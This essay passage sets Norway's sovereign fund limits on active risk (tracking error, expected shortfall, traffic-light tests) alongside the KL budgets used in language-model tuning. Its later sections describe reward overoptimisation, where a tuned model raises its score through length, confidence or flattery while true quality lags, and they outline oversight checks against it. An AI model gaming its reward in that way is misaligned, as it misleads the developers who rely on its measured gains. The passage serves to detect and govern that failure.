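The ministry's latest review was favourable. In *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)*, Døskeland and Sjuve (2025) estimated that active management had added NOK 611 billion since 1998 before costs and NOK 402 billion after costs. From 2021 to 2024, the fund beat its benchmark by 0.24 percentage points a year before costs, with a tracking error of 0.47%. Its information ratio was 0.51 before costs and 0.41 after. Døskeland had also been on the 2022 panel.

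The NOK 611 billion includes the growth of past gains, assuming the fund reinvested them at the benchmark's return. Without this growth, the monthly gains add up to NOK 245 billion. Both figures are valid, but the second is a better measure of what the managers earned.

Four years at an IR of 0.51 give a t-statistic of only about 1, too little to demonstrate skill. The longer record looks stronger, since the fund trailed its benchmark in only seven of 27 years. A manager with an even chance of beating the benchmark each year would do this well about 1% of the time. But we would also expect frequent small gains from a strategy that occasionally loses a lot, which is partly why the fund's record up to 2007 looked excellent.

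The choice of period matters too.

| Period | Average annual return above the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Five years to September 2025 | 0.30 points |
| 1998 to September 2025 | 0.24 points |
| Twenty years to 2025 | 0.12 points |

An owner should therefore choose the review periods in advance, before anyone knows which will look best.

Breaking down the total can also reveal problems. Property has not been part of the benchmark since 2017, so the bank pays for it by selling stocks and bonds, and compares property's return with theirs. On this measure, property had lost about NOK 130 billion. Døskeland and Sjuve (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, divided the annual shortfall into two parts. The decision to hold property accounted for 0.87 percentage points a year, and the choice of these particular properties over the broader market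 accounted for another 1.83. The second part suggests that the bank should change how it chooses properties, even if it still wants to own some. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026) reports that the bank overhauled its property strategy in November 2025.

In March 2026 the ministry kept the limit at 1.25 points. In *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), it agreed with the bank that the limit was sufficient under the current management model. It also said that regular reviews help the country keep to a long-term strategy through periods of weak results. Such a period had already begun in 2025, when the fund fell 0.28 points behind its benchmark. In the third quarter of 2026 it fell a further 0.18 points behind, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026).

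### A limit on extreme losses

Norges Bank's Executive Board sets a second limit, on expected shortfall, which it calculates over the worst 2.5% of annual returns relative to the benchmark. In September 2025 the estimated shortfall was 111 basis points, and the limit was 375.

If relative returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes would be 2.34 standard deviations below zero. A tracking error of 41 basis points would then imply an expected shortfall of 96 basis points, slightly less than the bank's estimate. At the tracking-error limit of 125 basis points, the expected shortfall would be 292 basis points, so the fund would reach its tracking-error limit well before its expected-shortfall limit.

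The second limit matters for positions with rare, large losses. For example, a strategy might gain 0.2 points in 39 years out of 40 and lose 4 points in the other. Its tracking error would be only 0.66 points, about half the limit, but its expected shortfall would be 4 points, above the limit of 3.75.

This works only if the data include such a loss. The bank's calculation uses all data since 2007, so it always includes the financial crisis. But the three-year tracking-error estimate no longer includes a crisis once three calm years have passed.

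### When risk exceeds the forecast

Ex-post tracking error can exceed the ex-ante figure because the risk model omits a shared factor or because markets become more volatile after the forecast. Positions may also change between reporting dates. A fund that spends half the year at a tracking error of 1% and the other half at 3% has an ex-post tracking error of about 2.2%, even if every report falls in the 1% half. Optimisation also tends to bias the ex-ante figure downwards, because it favours positions whose risk the model underestimates.

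Realised tracking error can also differ from the forecast by chance. Its standard error is about 21% of its value when calculated from 12 monthly returns, and 10% with 48. The Norwegian fund's realised tracking error was 0.47% from 2021 to 2024, which could easily differ by chance alone from the average forecast of 0.43% for the five years to September 2025.

Bank regulators use a *traffic-light test* to decide when a risk model has failed. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced it in 1996. Each day, a bank forecasts a loss that its actual loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators then count how many times this happens over 250 trading days.

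| Zone | Days with a larger loss | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 22% |

A result in the red zone almost certainly means the model is wrong. In the yellow zone, the bank has to look for the cause, which could be a flawed model, trading during the day or bad luck. A green result is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model with a true rate of 2% still has a 44% chance of producing one. The test also ignores the size of the losses, so it complements an expected-shortfall limit.

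The same reasoning applies to individual results. If the Norwegian fund's true average gain is 0.24 points a year and its tracking error is 0.47%, a year as bad as 2025 should occur about once every seven years, so one such year is no reason to change the model or the limit.

### Straying too far, or hardly at all

Unilever's pension fund and its manager, Mercury Asset Management, went to court after disagreeing about the meaning of a limit. Mercury, which Merrill Lynch later bought, was supposed to beat the benchmark by 1 percentage point a year and not to fall more than 3 points behind over any four quarters. It fell more than 10 points behind between January 1997 and March 1998. The fund's trustees sued for £130 million, arguing that Mercury had taken too much risk. The parties settled during the trial, in December 2001, reportedly for about £70 million, and Merrill Lynch did not admit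 liability.

If a shortfall of 3 points was meant to happen only one year in 20, the two figures imply a tracking error of about 2.4%. A gap of 10 points over 15 months would be more than four standard deviations below average. This strongly suggests that the fund's real risk was much higher than its guidelines implied, but it does not show whether the manager was negligent. The case ended without a judgment, so the court never decided whether the 3-point figure was a promise or only an expectation. An owner should say in advance what will happen after a breach, such as an immediate review or a forced reduction in risk.

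Other investors have complained of the opposite problem, the *closet index fund*, which charges for active management but stays very close to its benchmark. In 2020 Norway's Supreme Court ordered the asset manager DNB to pay about NOK 350 million to some 180,000 investors in such funds. In 2019 Britain's financial regulator fined a Henderson company £1.9 million. The company had reduced the active management of two funds and told its institutional clients, but had left retail investors paying the old fees for years.

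The harm in these cases came from the fees. If a fund charges 1 percentage point more than an index fund and has a tracking error of 1%, it needs an information ratio of 1 just to cover the difference. Norway's sovereign fund also stays close to its benchmark, but its total management costs are only about 0.04% a year.

Regulators often use *active share* to look for closet index funds. Active share is half the sum of the absolute differences between a fund's weights and the benchmark's. For the three-stock fund, it is (10 + 5 + 5) / 2, or 10%. The same formula applied to the probabilities of a language model's answers gives the total variation distance, which is 30% for the shift from 50/50 to 80/20. A small distance is less suspicious in a model than in an expensive fund. For example, a model may need to move only 0.04 nats from its reference to stop inventing sources.

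### Reviewing a tuning run

A developer can compare a tuning run with its plan in much the same way. Suppose the developer planned to move 2 nats from the reference. The score and the true reward had a correlation of 0.6 on the reference's answers, so the developer expected a true gain of 1.2 standard deviations from the square-root law. The run ended at 4.5 nats. The score rose by 2.5 standard deviations, and a stronger judge measured a true gain of 0.9.

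| | True gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Planned at 2 nats | 1.2 |
| Predicted at 4.5 nats with ideal training | 1.8 |
| Predicted from the actual rise in the score | 1.5 |
| Measured by the judge | 0.9 |

The run fell only 0.3 short of the planned gain, but it used more than twice the planned KL. Compared with the gain expected from that much KL, the shortfall is 0.9. Of this, 0.3 came from training that used KL on changes that did not raise the score. The other 0.6 came from the score being a poorer guide to the tuned model's answers than to the reference's. More efficient training could recover the first part, but the second calls for a better reward model. Separating the two is as useful here as it was for Norway's property losses. If the judge's ratings of the change have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.05, so chance could not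 explain a gap this large.

The developer can also look for the equivalent of systematic factors, such as length, confidence or flattery. If the reward model adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, and tuned answers are 300 words longer, length accounts for 0.6 points of the higher score. As with the fund's exposure to liquidity, the developer can then work out before release how much of the gain would disappear if the reward model were wrong to favor longer answers.

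To measure the worst cases, the developer can average the change in true reward over the 2.5% of prompts where it fell most. But noisy ratings make some prompts look much worse by chance. Even if nothing has changed, rating errors with a standard deviation of 1 point will produce an average drop of 2.3 points in the worst 2.5%. The developer should therefore generate new answers to those prompts and have them rated again. Prompts that exposed real failures in earlier models should stay in the test permanently, just as the financial crisis stays in Norges Bank's calculation.

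A traffic-light test can check the developer's forecasts. For each of 40 kinds of prompt, the developer forecasts a minimum true gain, and the result should fall below it only 5% of the time. If the forecasts are right and their errors are independent, two misses are normal. There is a 5% chance of five or more, which would justify an investigation, and a chance of less than 0.1% of eight or more, which should stop the release. But a bias in the judge could affect many kinds of prompt at once, so the developer should also have people check a sample of the judge's ratings.

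The bank leaves headroom mainly because market turmoil can raise a fund's measured risk without any trades. That reason does not apply to KL on a fixed set of prompts, which changes only when the model does. Average KL can still shift if users ask different questions. If KL is 1 nat on chat and 9 nats on coding, increasing coding's share of prompts from 10% to 50% raises the average from 1.8 nats to 5. A developer who expects such a shift should set separate budgets for chat and coding.

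A hard limit also does less damage in tuning than in investing, because a developer can return to an earlier saved version instead of locking in a loss. The developer has little reason to wait for a recovery, because an overoptimised model will usually get worse if training continues on the same score. The Norwegian fund, by contrast, regained most of its losses when markets calmed down.

In Norway, the ministry sets the fund's tracking-error limit and hires outside reviewers. The bank's board adds its own limits, and the fund's managers work within both. The bank can ask the ministry for a higher limit, as it did in 2014, but cannot raise the limit itself. Likewise, the team that runs the training at an AI company should not be able to raise its own KL budget just because the score is still improving. Someone else should approve the increase, using a test that was not used in training.

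### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely review an AI model's limit against its results. Developers publish system cards with many new models, but these usually focus on tests of the finished model's abilities and risks. Those tests matter more than a KL figure for deciding whether a model is safe to use, but they don't show how far tuning moved the model, how far the developer meant to move it, or whether the actual gain matched the forecast.

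Research reports often give more detail about training. Ivison and colleagues, for example, published Tmax's training settings and a case of cheating, but had no KL coefficient or budget to report. Publishing the final KL is more useful when developers drop the penalty, because readers then have no other direct measure of drift.

A developer could report the reference, the prompt mix, the measured gain and the final KL over whole answers without revealing much about its methods. Readers could then compare successive versions of one company's model, as long as the reference and the prompts stayed the same. Comparisons between companies would be much less informative, since one company's reference may already include extensive tuning that another would count as drift.
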